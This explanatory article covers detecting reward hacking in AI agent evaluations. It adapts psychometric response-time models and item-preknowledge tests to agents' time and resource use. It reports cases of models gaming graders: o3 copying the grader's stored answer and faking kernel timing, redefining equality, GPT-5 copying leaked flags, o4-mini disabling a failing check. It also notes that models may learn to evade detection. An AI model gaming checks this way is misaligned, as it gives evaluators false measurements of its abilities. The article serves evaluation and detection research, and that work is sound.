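# Using time and resource signatures to detect reward hacking in agent evaluations

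## Reward hacking in agent evaluations and the idea of checking effort

An agent evaluation tests what an AI system can do when it works through a task by itself. The system, called an agent, is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a command shell or a web browser and reading the result before it takes the next step. Developers, government institutes and independent testers use these evaluations to judge how capable a model is at programming, cybersecurity or research. Some agents exploit a flaw in the task or in the program that marks it to pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Evaluators mostly look for it by reading records of what the agent did. Another idea comes from educational testing, where a string of very quick correct answers can suggest that an examinee saw the questions in advance. Similarly, an evaluator could check whether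 an agent passed a task suspiciously quickly or with suspiciously few resources.

### Tasks, runs and graders

An evaluation is a collection of tasks, each with written instructions and a place for the agent to work, usually an isolated computer environment (a sandbox) containing some files. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, including the full record of its actions and the time and resources it used. A grader, either code or another model, decides whether the run passed. The score is usually the share of runs that pass, though some tasks award points on an open scale.

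*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes one such procedure from start to finish. The software builds a task from a fixed random seed. The agent receives a short prompt that points it to a file of instructions, then issues commands one at a time, reading the output of each before issuing the next, until it finishes or fifteen minutes run out. It must save its results in a particular folder. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the correct answer on data the agent has not seen and marks the run pass or fail. The system also logs every command, every file the agent reads or writes, and the resources it uses. A separate program replays that log against fixed rules to look for exploits, so the benchmark can record a run as both correct and hacked.

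The log also contains the time, tokens, steps, tool calls and money that the run used. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.) Together these form the run's resource signature, which an evaluator can use as evidence about how the agent did the task. An evaluator who keeps a log like Thaman's already has most of these numbers.

### What reward hacking looks like

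In an evaluation, reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or grader instead of doing the intended task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever scored well. If the reward has a loophole, training can strengthen behaviour that exploits it. The term is slightly inaccurate for evaluations, because nothing in them rewards the model. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by the independent testing organisation METR, treats reward hacking in evaluations as behaviour learned in training and carried over.

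METR's examples came from o3, then a new reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The grader timed the kernel and compared its output with a correct answer that the grader had already computed. o3 wrote code that searched back through the running program, found the grader's stored answer and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronisation step that the timer relied on, so the kernel seemed to take almost no time. In another case, o3 redefined equality between results so that any output matched the correct one.

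How often this happened depended heavily on the tasks. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large suite of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that the agent's view of the whole scoring function on RE-Bench may explain part of the gap, along with the greater difficulty of the tasks. The skilled people whom METR paid to attempt its tasks had money riding on their scores too, and METR knew of only one who had hacked in a comparable way. (A few did start their clocks late.)

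Later in 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its own evaluation logs. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* divides the cheating it found into two kinds. In one, solution contamination, the agent gets information that the evaluator did not mean it to have. This happened on Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the agent must recover a secret string, the "flag", from a vulnerable system. Many of the puzzles come from past competitions, and contestants have posted walkthroughs online. GPT-5 downloaded one of these, searched it for text in the format of a flag, and in its next turn submitted what it found.

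In the other kind, grader gaming, the agent passes the automatic check without solving the underlying problem. On CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through one specific, known software flaw. In one task, the right malformed request would send the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent an unending stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and it passed because the grader checked whether the server was unresponsive. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs from open-source projects, o4-mini was given a bug that made an internal check fail, and it disabled the check instead of fixing the bug.

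Evaluators often call all of this cheating, but they define it differently. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if the agent uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either outside the task's scope or against the rules. CAISI asks only whether the agent violated the evaluator's intent. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* explains that the model's own understanding is a separate matter, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way. CAISI's definition suits a check on effort better, because a token count could at most suggest that the agent skipped the work and could hardly show whether it knew it was breaking a rule.

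### What undetected hacks do to a score

An evaluator who misses a hack credits the model with an ability it has not shown, and the error can be very large. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent would complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same agent software. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

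METR's standard practice is to mark detected reward-hacking attempts as failures, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. Dropping them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left several of the longest and most informative tasks with no data. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The task suite was already too easy to give reliable figures above 16 hours, but the treatment of the detected attempts still changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

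Reward hacking also distorts pass rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode and audited each run individually. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of tasks honestly. Cheating accounted for 37.1% of all passes. Kouremetis contrasts this with CAISI's earlier finding of cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because CAISI's figure is a share of all logs, including failures. Rankings can also be unfair, since a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions can rank below one that doesn't.

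These rates go out of date quickly. In July 2026 Constantin reported the UK institute's results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of its 475 runs. By December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) was citing a report that the two companies' newest models are far less likely to cheat. This may well be real progress, but METR had warned in its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to evade detection.

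### The premise that shortcuts are cheaper

Checking effort is based on the premise that an agent takes a shortcut because doing so is easier than doing the task. A hacked run should therefore use less time, fewer tokens or fewer steps than an honest one.

Thaman describes one such run. The task was to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log file, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. An o3 run used two: it listed the files in the task folder, found one that belonged to the grader, and copied the answers from it. In typical reasoning before this type of exploit, the model writes that looking at such a file first "would be much more efficient" than scanning the logs.

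Thaman also tested what happens when honest work gets longer. Each task had a standard version and a hard one, with the same loopholes in both. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. None of the 13 models hacked less on the hard versions, and most hacked noticeably more. For example, o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Two Claude models that had never hacked on the standard versions hacked in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on the hard ones, although increases that small could be due to chance.

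This is decent evidence that agents turn to shortcuts when the honest route is long. It is much weaker evidence that hacked runs take little effort, because the two-call run is a single case and the medians of 12 and 23 both describe honest runs. The hard versions also had decoys, tighter time limits and extra hidden checks, which may also have raised the rates.

A hack can also be "easier" in the sense that it is more likely to work, even if it takes longer. An agent might spend a long time on an elaborate hack because it has little chance of solving the problem legitimately. Shortcuts also often fail. CAISI found that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes. For example, every model it examined tried to guess flags on Cybench, and no guess was right. An agent that tries a few failed shortcuts and then does the task properly will have used more time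 and resources than one that started honestly.

Still, METR's experience with o3 shows why checking effort could be useful. On RE-Bench, METR found hacks by looking for abnormally high scores and then reading those runs. This didn't work on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail and no score can exceed 1, so METR had another model read the agent's outputs and report suspicious ones. Passes on such tasks all get the same score, but the time and tokens used vary, so evaluators could look for outliers there. The check also wouldn't depend on the agent describing its own hack. In Thaman's data, 28% of exploits came with no explicit rationale in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. But there are few published tests of time or cost as a sign of cheating by agents, and for now much of the argument relies on the comparison with exams.

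### How far the comparison with exams holds

In this comparison, the agent corresponds to the examinee. Testing programmes can treat a person's working speed as fairly steady during a test, but an agent's speed depends on the company serving the model and the software around it, as well as on the model itself. METR declines to publish exact completion times for this reason.

In an agent evaluation, the task corresponds to the item, the testing profession's word for a single question. An exam item usually requires one short piece of thinking, while an agent may have many honest ways to complete a task, some several times longer than others.

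Testing specialists call an item compromised when they know or suspect that it has leaked, and they say that an examinee who saw an item or its answer before the test has item preknowledge. For agents, a compromised item is a task whose solution or grader is exposed. The analogy is imperfect because an examinee with preknowledge arrives with the answer, whereas an agent commonly has to find it during the run, which takes time or other resources. A model that saw the benchmark in its training data would be a closer match, but CAISI treats that as a separate problem from solution contamination. The analogy fits grader gaming even less well. The nearest equivalent would be an examinee who tampers with the marking machine, and having seen the questions doesn't explain how long that should take.

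Finally, resource use takes the place of response time. Resource use has several measures, including tokens and elapsed time, which can point in different directions. A run may use few tokens and still take an hour because the agent is waiting for a program to finish. Human completion times are also a poor baseline. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because agents take fewer actions, so an agent that finishes much faster than a person may not have cheated.

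### Three meanings of effort

Effort can refer to the resources the agent used, how early its reasoning was sufficient, or how fast its product runs. The resource signature records the first of these, such as the two tool calls in Thaman's log-file task. It can miss a model that reaches its answer in the first few lines of its chain of thought and then keeps writing to the usual length, because the total looks normal. A method called TRACE tries to expose this by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the answer already passes.

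The speed of the product is a property of what the agent submits, usually code. o3's fake kernel appeared to finish almost instantly. A graphics processor can only move and process data so fast, so a tester could reject that timing without comparing it to any other run. The time and resources o3 used to produce the kernel might have looked ordinary. It had to find where the grader kept its answer, disable the synchronisation, and write code to switch it back on whenever the kernel ran outside the scoring program, which may have taken as long as writing a genuine kernel.

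## The lognormal model of response times

A tester needs to estimate how long the work should have taken before calling a time too short. Computerised exams record how long each examinee spends on each item, and testing specialists usually analyse those records with the model in *A lognormal model for response times on test items* (van der Linden, 2006). In this model, the time depends on how fast the person works, how much time the item takes, and random variation.

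### Why raw times mislead

Raw response times can mislead about speed when items require different amounts of work. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) gives the example of two addition items. One asks for 375 + 229, and the other adds 58 and 79 to the same two numbers. If one examinee takes 9 seconds on the short sum and another takes 13 seconds on the long one, the second examinee may well have worked faster, because there was more to add.

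In physics, average speed is distance divided by time. For tests, van der Linden replaces distance with the labour an item requires, so the response time is the labour divided by the person's speed. Nobody can observe labour or speed directly, but a tester can estimate both because many people answer each item and each person answers many items.

An item's time intensity is the amount of labour it requires, which is different from its difficulty. The long sum takes more time than the short one but is barely harder. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks* (Lee, Hao and colleagues, 2019) found a starker case in 445 people's work on an online task about volcanoes. Two of the three easiest items were a multiple-choice question, which typically took about 7 seconds, and an exercise in placing seismometers around a volcano, which typically took about 43 seconds. A response time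 of 8 seconds would be unremarkable for the question but very short for the exercise.

Items affect response times so strongly that the times of two unconnected people can be strongly correlated. Van der Linden arbitrarily chose two students from a large data set who could not have communicated, and found a correlation of 0.89 between their times on 15 items.

Raw times are even less useful when examinees answer different items. van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, describes an adaptive test, in which software chooses harder items for people who are doing well. The examinees' ability and speed were unrelated, but the more able ones spent longer on the test because they were given harder items, which took more time. Ranking examinees by total time would have made the weaker ones look fast. van der Linden and Guo (2008), in *Bayesian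 Procedures for Identifying Aberrant Response-Time Patterns in Adaptive Testing*, therefore separate a person's speed from the time the items require before looking for abnormal times.

### The formula

The model uses the natural logarithm of the response time, partly because this turns labour divided by speed into a subtraction. Taking logs also makes the distribution roughly symmetrical. Without logs, a few very long times stretch it to the right, because times cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. Equal distances on the log scale are equal ratios, so taking 20 seconds instead of 40 is as large a departure as taking 40 instead of 80.

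For person i and item j, the model is:

ln Tᵢⱼ = βⱼ − τᵢ + εᵢⱼ, where εᵢⱼ ~ N(0, 1/αⱼ²)

In other words, the log time is normally distributed with mean βⱼ − τᵢ and standard deviation 1/αⱼ. The time itself then has a lognormal distribution, with density:

f(t) = αⱼ / (t√(2π)) × exp{−½[αⱼ(ln t − (βⱼ − τᵢ))]²}

The time intensity βⱼ is the average log time for the item across the population. A value of 4.0 corresponds to about 55 seconds, since e⁴ ≈ 55. The speed τᵢ measures how much faster or slower the person is than average, which the model sets at zero. Someone with a speed of 0.3 typically takes 26% less time than an average person on every item.

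The discrimination αⱼ describes how closely times on the item cluster around their predicted value. With a discrimination of 2, the standard deviation of the log time is 0.5, and about two-thirds of a person's times on such items would fall between 0.6 and 1.65 times the predicted one. Times vary less randomly when discrimination is higher, so a single time gives a more precise estimate of the person's speed.

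With discrimination defined this way, working faster saves the same proportion of time on every item. Fox, Klotzke and Simsek (2023), in *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times*, consider it more natural to let the effect of speed vary between items. Their version multiplies the person's speed by a separate factor for each item, and their software can fit either version.

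### A worked example

Suppose an item has a time intensity of 4.0 and a discrimination of 2, and a person with a speed of 0.3 answers it. The predicted log time is 4.0 − 0.3 = 3.7, or about 40 seconds. (This is the median. The mean is about 46 seconds, because the long times pull it up.)

The person actually answers in 8 seconds. The log of 8 is 2.08, which is 1.62 below the prediction. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation gives the residual, a measure of how unusual the time is for this person on this item:

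residual = αⱼ(ln tᵢⱼ − (βⱼ − τᵢ)) = 2 × (2.08 − 3.7) ≈ −3.2

If the model is right, the person would answer such an item this quickly only about once in 1,700 attempts. Residuals this low would still occur regularly in a large testing programme. If 2,000 honest people each answered 50 items, about 60 of their 100,000 response times would have them.

Now suppose a person with a speed of 1.0 also answers in 8 seconds. This person works about 2.7 times as fast as average, so the predicted log time is 3.0, or about 20 seconds, and the residual is only −1.8. Honest work would produce a time this short about once in 30 responses, so the person would probably have one or two on a 50-item test, and a tester would have little reason to query this one.

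The residual also depends on the item's discrimination. If the discrimination were 1 instead of 2, the residual for the original, slower person would be −1.6, and about 1 response in 19 would be that quick or quicker.

A speed of 1.0 may be rare. Lee and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.08 for speed on the volcano task, or a standard deviation of about 0.28, so hardly anyone in that population would work that fast. A tester can use the person's other response times to check whether such a speed is plausible.

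The speed estimate comes from the same response times that the residuals are used to check. One quick answer in 50 hardly changes it. But if someone answered every item in a fifth of the time they would normally need, their estimated speed would rise by about 1.6 and most of the residuals would look ordinary. Residuals can therefore expose a person who is much quicker on some items than on others, but if someone is equally quick on all of them, only the speed estimate would look odd.

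### Fit to real exams

In the 2006 paper, van der Linden fitted the model to times from a test in the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, which the US military gives to recruits. The lognormal model fitted the data very well, but a model in which the times themselves follow a normal distribution could not reproduce their skew. Giving every item the same discrimination made the fit only slightly worse.

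van der Linden shows how he checked the fit, using 48 items and 2,000 examinees. For each observed time, he calculated the model's probability of a longer one. If the model is correct, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a plot of their cumulative distribution should follow a straight diagonal line. Even the worst-fitting item came reasonably close.

The model fit slightly less well for very short times, which matter most for detecting cheating. In several later applications, van der Linden found that some items had slightly fewer very short times than the model predicted. One likely reason is that the lognormal distribution allows any time above zero, while a person needs at least a moment to read the question. For those items, a large negative residual would be somewhat more unusual than the model implies.

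Lee and colleagues found that the lognormal distribution also fit total times well on the volcano task, where people had no time limit. It fit better than the gamma and Weibull distributions, which are also skewed, except for eight people who took unusually long.

### Estimating the parameters

Response times alone do not determine the scale's zero point, because the model's predictions depend only on the differences between time intensities and speeds. Adding 1 to every time intensity and every speed would leave all the predictions unchanged. Van der Linden removes this ambiguity by setting the average speed to zero.

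He then uses Gibbs sampling, a simulation method that starts from provisional values and repeatedly updates one group of parameters at a time while holding the others fixed. To update a person's speed, the program subtracts each observed log time from the item's time intensity, which gives a rough estimate of speed from each item. It averages these estimates, giving more weight to items with high discrimination, and pulls the result towards the population average, more strongly for people who have answered few items. It then draws a new value at random from around the result, to reflect the remaining uncertainty.

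The program estimates time intensities in much the same way, except that it averages over people instead of items. Discrimination has no equally simple formula, so the program proposes a new value and accepts or rejects it according to how well it fits the response times.

After many rounds, the analyst discards the early ones, which still depend on the starting values, and averages the rest. Lee and colleagues, for example, ran two separate simulations of 15,000 rounds, discarded the first 5,000 of each, and checked that the two had converged on the same answer.

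The spread of the remaining values shows how uncertain each estimate is, and an analyst can carry this uncertainty over to the residuals. The software from Fox and colleagues reports the probability that a residual exceeds a chosen threshold. It can also sum the squares of a person's residuals to find people whose times fit the model badly overall. Because squaring removes the minus signs, the sum does not distinguish a long pause from a suspiciously quick answer.

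### Linking speed and ability

The lognormal model does not include whether the answer was correct. In a 2007 article in *Psychometrika*, van der Linden combined it with a response model, which gives the probability of a correct answer. According to *A Quadratic Bifactor Hierarchical Model for Jointly Modelling the Nonlinear Relationship*, the resulting hierarchical framework dominates research that studies response times and correctness together.

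The framework has two levels. The lower level contains the time model and the response model, which share no parameters. In van der Linden's version, a person with ability θᵢ answers item j correctly with probability:

pᵢⱼ = cⱼ + (1 − cⱼ)Φ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here bⱼ is the item's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker people, and cⱼ is the chance of guessing correctly. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability. The upper level links the two models by letting ability correlate with speed across people, and difficulty with time intensity across items.

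Some earlier models instead include time in the formula for the probability of a correct answer, because people make more mistakes when they hurry. Van der Linden argues that this confuses two relationships. A person who speeds up will usually become less accurate, but a fast person is not necessarily less accurate than a slow one. As long as each person keeps to one pace during the test, a single speed and a single ability are enough to describe them.

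The correlations vary between tests. The first four rows below are estimates that van der Linden collected, and the last is from Lee and colleagues.

| Test | Ability and speed | Difficulty and time intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Armed services arithmetic test | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| US accountancy exam (Uniform CPA Exam) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Business school admission test (GMAT), quantitative section | −0.25 | −0.33 |
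| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Volcano task | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The volcano task had only 11 items, so its estimated correlation of 0.22 is very uncertain, and the true value could be negative. Van der Linden attributes the mixed signs of the correlations between ability and speed to time management. In his explanation, able people know how to speed up when the time limit is tight, and they slow down to use the extra time when it is generous.

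Because of these correlations, a person's answers can improve the estimate of their speed. Van der Linden and Guo used answers this way in one of their procedures for finding abnormal times on the GMAT. The benefit is usually small, since a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variation in speed.

Adding the answers to the model doesn't show how the person arrived at them. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* describes the framework as a measurement model rather than a model of the process behind a response. A correct answer with a residual of −3.2 could come from a lucky guess or from having seen the question before.

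### When times are not independent

The framework makes three conditional independence assumptions. Once it accounts for a person's speed, their times on different items are unrelated. Once it accounts for their ability, their answers to different items are unrelated. Once it accounts for both, the time they spend on an item is unrelated to whether they answer it correctly.

The assumption that response times are independent matters when a tester combines several residuals. A residual of −2 or lower should occur about once in 44 responses. If the times are independent, two particular items will both have residuals that low about once in 1,900 cases. But if the person rushed through both items, the residuals have the same cause, and seeing both is much less surprising.

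Independence fails when people change pace during a test. They may start slowly, tire, or hurry as time runs out. Van der Linden notes that a shared reading passage can also violate independence, because some people read it all before answering anything while others go back to it for each item.

People may also use different methods. *Conditional Dependence between Response Time and Accuracy* (Bolsinova, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 1400 − 797, which one person might work out in their head and another on paper. The paper also explains why a cause is hard to infer from times and answers alone. Someone who becomes more careful will be slower and more accurate, while someone who loses concentration will be slower and less accurate. If both happen during a test, the effects can partly cancel out.

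How much this matters in practice seems to depend on the test. On the accountancy exam, candidates received the items in random order, so van der Linden could separate changes of pace from differences between items. Candidates were slower at the start, but by no more than 1.3 seconds on average for any item, compared with a typical time of about a minute. He also applied the formal tests of independence from *Statistical Tests of Conditional Independence Between Responses and/or Response Times* (van der Linden and Glas, 2010). The violations they detected were tiny, with an average correlation of only 0.06 between times on pairs of items after the model had accounted for speed.

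Those results come from a single professional exam, where candidates have good reason to work steadily. Huang (2026), in *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed*, cites growing evidence that response times and answers often remain related after the model accounts for speed and ability. In Huang's simulations, the standard framework gave biased estimates when this happened. Huang proposes a model in which people can switch between a faster and a slower way of responding from one item to the next. This model fitted data from a large-scale assessment better than the standard framework.

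Item preknowledge also breaks the assumption of constant speed. Someone who has seen ten of the questions may answer those ten quickly and work through the rest at their normal pace. Tests for preknowledge use this difference in speed, but a candidate who runs short of time and rushes the last ten items can produce similar negative residuals.

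## How testing programmes detect examinees who saw the questions

Testing programmes use statistics to detect preknowledge because proctors and cameras rarely catch an examinee who cheated before arriving. The statistical tests differ mainly in what the investigator has to know beforehand. The simplest needs only the normal time for each item. Another also needs a list of compromised items, and the most ambitious try to identify both who cheated and which items leaked. The consequences of cheating can be serious. In 2010, the American Board of Internal Medicine suspended the certifications of 139 physicians for soliciting or sharing exam questions through preparation courses.

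### Comparing each time with the person's other times

Investigators can use Van der Linden and Guo's check without suspecting particular items. It leaves out the response time for one item, estimates the person's speed from all their other times, and uses that speed to predict how long the omitted item should have taken. Leaving the item out prevents a very quick answer from raising the speed estimate used to judge it.

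The residual has the same form as in the lognormal model, except that it also allows for uncertainty about the person's speed:

residual = (ln tᵢⱼ − (βⱼ − τ̂ᵢ)) / √(1/αⱼ² + vᵢ)

Here τ̂ᵢ is the speed estimated from the other items and vᵢ is the variance of that estimate. On a 40-item test where every item has a discrimination of 2, vᵢ is only about 0.006, so the denominator is 0.506 instead of 0.5. The variance matters more near the start of an adaptive test, when the software has recorded few response times.

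If the predicted time for an item is 40 seconds, a conventional cut-off of −1.96 would flag any time below about 15 seconds. If the model is right, an honest examinee falls below the cut-off on 2.5% of items, or an average of one on a 40-item test, and nearly two-thirds of honest examinees would have at least one flag. Preknowledge that saved a third of the time on an item would be flagged only about 12% of the time, while preknowledge that cut the time to about a quarter would be flagged 73% of the time. A single flagged answer is therefore weak evidence, and an investigator would want to see several.

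The check also gets weaker the more items the person has seen in advance, because their quick answers raise the estimate of their speed. If they had seen half the items, each quick answer would look only about half as unusual on the log scale, and their honest answers would start to look slow.

The pattern of response times across items can still be informative when overall speed is not. In *Expanding the Lognormal Response Time (LNRT) model to detect test malpractice*, the testing company PSI analysed real data from a situation where many people had preknowledge. PSI found that the shape of a person's response-time profile, meaning how their times rose and fell relative to the items' time demands, was a more sensitive index than overall speed or overall variability.

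In *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*, Qian, Staniewska and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to two large professional exams. They estimated the item parameters from people who took each exam early, before questions had much time to circulate, and then looked for unexpectedly quick correct answers among people who took it later. In the exam with a fixed set of questions, 2 of 111 questions looked possibly exposed, and 2 of 1,172 candidates showed signs of preknowledge on several questions. The adaptive exam showed no signs of preknowledge. Nobody knows how many of these candidates had really seen questions, so the low counts could mean that few had or that the method missed those who had.

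An examinee who knows about the check might try to slow down. Van der Linden considers this difficult because the expected times for items on a typical test easily differ by a factor of five to eight. The examinee would have to know roughly how long each item should take and reproduce that pattern while watching the clock and answering the remaining questions. A cruder disguise is to hurry through the leaked questions and then wait on one item to bring the total time up to normal, but this produces a long run of negative residuals and one very large positive one. Two people could also split a test, one solving the odd-numbered items and the other the even-numbered ones, and swap answers. Each would then be slow and fast on alternate items, which the residual check would detect immediately.

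Van der Linden made the argument about faking mainly with collusion in mind, where the cheats have not seen the items before. It is less convincing for preknowledge, because a person who studied the questions at home could also have timed themselves on them, or could pause for a plausible length of time before answering.

### Comparing compromised items with clean ones

Sometimes a programme knows which items leaked, perhaps because it found them on a website. It can then check whether an examinee worked faster on those items than on items with no known leak. Sinharay (2020), in *Detection of Item Preknowledge Using Response Times*, turned this comparison into a single statistic.

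The investigator first estimates the person's speed twice, once from the compromised items and once from the clean ones. Each estimate is the average of βⱼ − ln tᵢⱼ with weights αⱼ², and its variance is 1 divided by the sum of the weights. The statistic is the difference between the two speeds divided by its standard error:

z = (τ̂_compromised − τ̂_clean) / √(1/Σαⱼ² + 1/Σαₖ²)

The first sum covers the compromised items and the second covers the clean ones. If the person has no preknowledge, they have one speed throughout, and z follows a standard normal distribution. An investigator can therefore choose a false positive rate in advance and read the cut-off from a table.

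Suppose a test has 10 compromised items and 30 clean ones, all with a discrimination of 2. The variances of the two speed estimates are 1/40 and 1/120, which add up to 1/30, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.18. If an examinee's speed is 0.4 higher on the compromised items, meaning they took a third less time than their pace on the clean items would predict, then z = 0.4/0.18, or about 2.2. About one in 70 honest examinees would score that high.

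This is a large gain over single residuals. A third less time on one item would usually go unnoticed, but ten such items together are fairly suspicious. They are still far from proof, since about 28 of 2,000 honest examinees would reach the same value. If the true difference is 0.4, a cut-off that flags 5% of honest examinees would catch about 71% of those with preknowledge, and one that flags 1% would catch about 45%.

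The number of items in each group matters too. With 20 compromised and 20 clean items, the same difference in speed would give a z of 2.5, but with 5 compromised and 35 clean it would give only 1.7. Adding clean items helps little once the small compromised group accounts for most of the uncertainty.

Errors in the list do more damage. If only five of the ten listed items had really leaked to this person, the average difference would fall to 0.2 and z to 1.1. If all ten had leaked but so had ten of the supposedly clean items, z would be about 1.5. Such errors are likely because different groups of examinees may have seen different leaked questions. The clean items also need to be comparable to the listed ones in other ways. If the listed items all came at the end of the test, someone running out of time would get a high z without having seen any of them beforehand.

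Later work has mostly refined this comparison. When the item parameters are known, Sinharay's z is the same as a signed likelihood ratio. The ratio measures how much better the response times are explained by two speeds than by one, and its sign gives the direction of the difference. *Speed Difference Detection Based on Response Time Data* compares this ratio with two Bayesian alternatives, a Bayes factor and a posterior probability. In simulations, the Bayes factor was the most sensitive to differences in speed, and the posterior probability largely agreed with the likelihood ratio about which examinees were normal.

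An investigator can also combine response times with answers. Sinharay and Johnson (2019), in *The Use of Item Scores and Response Times to Detect Examinees*, did this with a statistical test for examinees who were faster and more often right on the compromised items. The test ignores differences in the other direction, since preknowledge shouldn't make anyone slower or less accurate. In their simulations, the false positive rate was very close to the one they had chosen, and the detection rate was satisfactory. The simulations assumed that the investigator knew exactly which items had leaked.

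Answers can be fairly informative even without response times. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes McLeod's method for adaptive tests, which updates the probability that a person had preknowledge each time they answer a question. On a 28-item test with 15 compromised items, the method detected 80% of people with preknowledge and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. These conditions were favourable because more than half of the test had leaked.

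### Inferring who saw which items

Once a testing programme has a list of compromised items, it still has to identify who saw them. The gated lognormal model of Kasli, Zopluoglu and Toton (2023), in *A Deterministic Gated Lognormal Response Time Model to Identify Examinees*, gives each person two speeds, one for working normally and one for answering questions they have already seen. The second speed applies only when the person had preknowledge and the item is compromised, a condition called the "gate". The software estimates both speeds and the probability that each person belongs to the preknowledge group. The model's performance depends heavily on identifying the compromised items correctly, a weakness it shares with Sinharay's statistic.

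Lee and Wollack's mixture model needs less information. They describe it in a chapter of *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020), edited by Margolis and Feinberg. The investigator names some items that are almost certainly clean, and the model assumes that these work the same way for everyone. It then divides the examinees into two groups and allows the remaining items to be easier and quicker for one group. In simulations, it performed well when the investigator named only 20% of the items as clean.

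The model did much worse on real data. Lee and Wollack used a professional certification exam for which the testing programme had flagged 61 of the 170 items as compromised and 21 examinees for some kind of fraud. They mixed the flagged examinees with different numbers of unflagged ones and checked how many the model put in the preknowledge group. They repeated each test 20 times with different unflagged examinees.

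| Items treated as clean | Flagged examinees in the sample | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 109 unflagged items | 10% | 46% | 6.8% | 39% |
| All 109 unflagged items | 20% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 25 unflagged items in their first use | 10% | 32% | 8.4% | 24% |
| 25 unflagged items in their first use | 20% | 35% | 8.1% | 41% |

Oddly, the model detected nobody in the second row, where people with suspected preknowledge were more common. This may be partly because Lee and Wollack raised the proportion of suspected cases by removing honest examinees, which halved the sample from 210 people to 105.

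The choice of items also mattered. In a further test, compromised items made up three-quarters of the exam. When Lee and Wollack picked 24 compromised items on which the flagged examinees had been especially fast and accurate, the model detected 57% of those examinees, with a precision of 23%. When they picked 24 compromised items that were more typical, it detected none. The 57% is probably inflated, because they chose those items using the same differences that the model uses for detection.

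All these rates are calculated as if the programme's list were correct, but it may include people who saw no questions and omit some who did. Lee and Wollack think omissions are likely, since programmes require strong evidence before accusing anyone. They also mention that an earlier analysis by Boughton and colleagues found 95 candidates with much shorter times than expected, only 6 of whom were on the programme's list. The other 89 could include undetected cheats, but it would be surprising if most of them had cheated.

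Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection*, start with neither list. Their model gives each person a hidden label ξᵢ, which is 1 if they had preknowledge, and each item a hidden label ηⱼ, which is 1 if it leaked. With the symbols used for the lognormal model, it becomes:

log odds of a correct answer = θᵢ − bⱼ + ξᵢηⱼδ

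ln Tᵢⱼ ~ N(βⱼ − τᵢ − ξᵢηⱼγ, κ)

The product ξᵢηⱼ is 1 only when a person with preknowledge answers a leaked item. In that case, the log odds of a correct answer go up by δ and the expected log time goes down by γ. If δ were 1 and γ were 0.4, someone's chance of answering correctly would rise from 50% to 73%, and they would take a third less time.

This can work without a list because cheating makes the same people unusually fast and accurate on the same items. The software tries many combinations of labels for people and items, and calculates how probable each label is. Investigators can then set the threshold so that the expected share of honest people among those flagged stays below a chosen limit. That share is more useful than a false positive rate for deciding whom to investigate, because it describes precision directly.

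The method relies on strong assumptions. In the basic model, everyone with preknowledge saw all the leaked items and benefited by the same amount, although investigators can relax the second condition. The model of normal behaviour also has to be right, because the method attributes any departure from it to preknowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest checking that model on data from an earlier test with no leaks. In their simulations, the method still performed well under several kinds of wrong assumption, and it was more accurate when it used response times as well as answers.

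### How much time preknowledge saves

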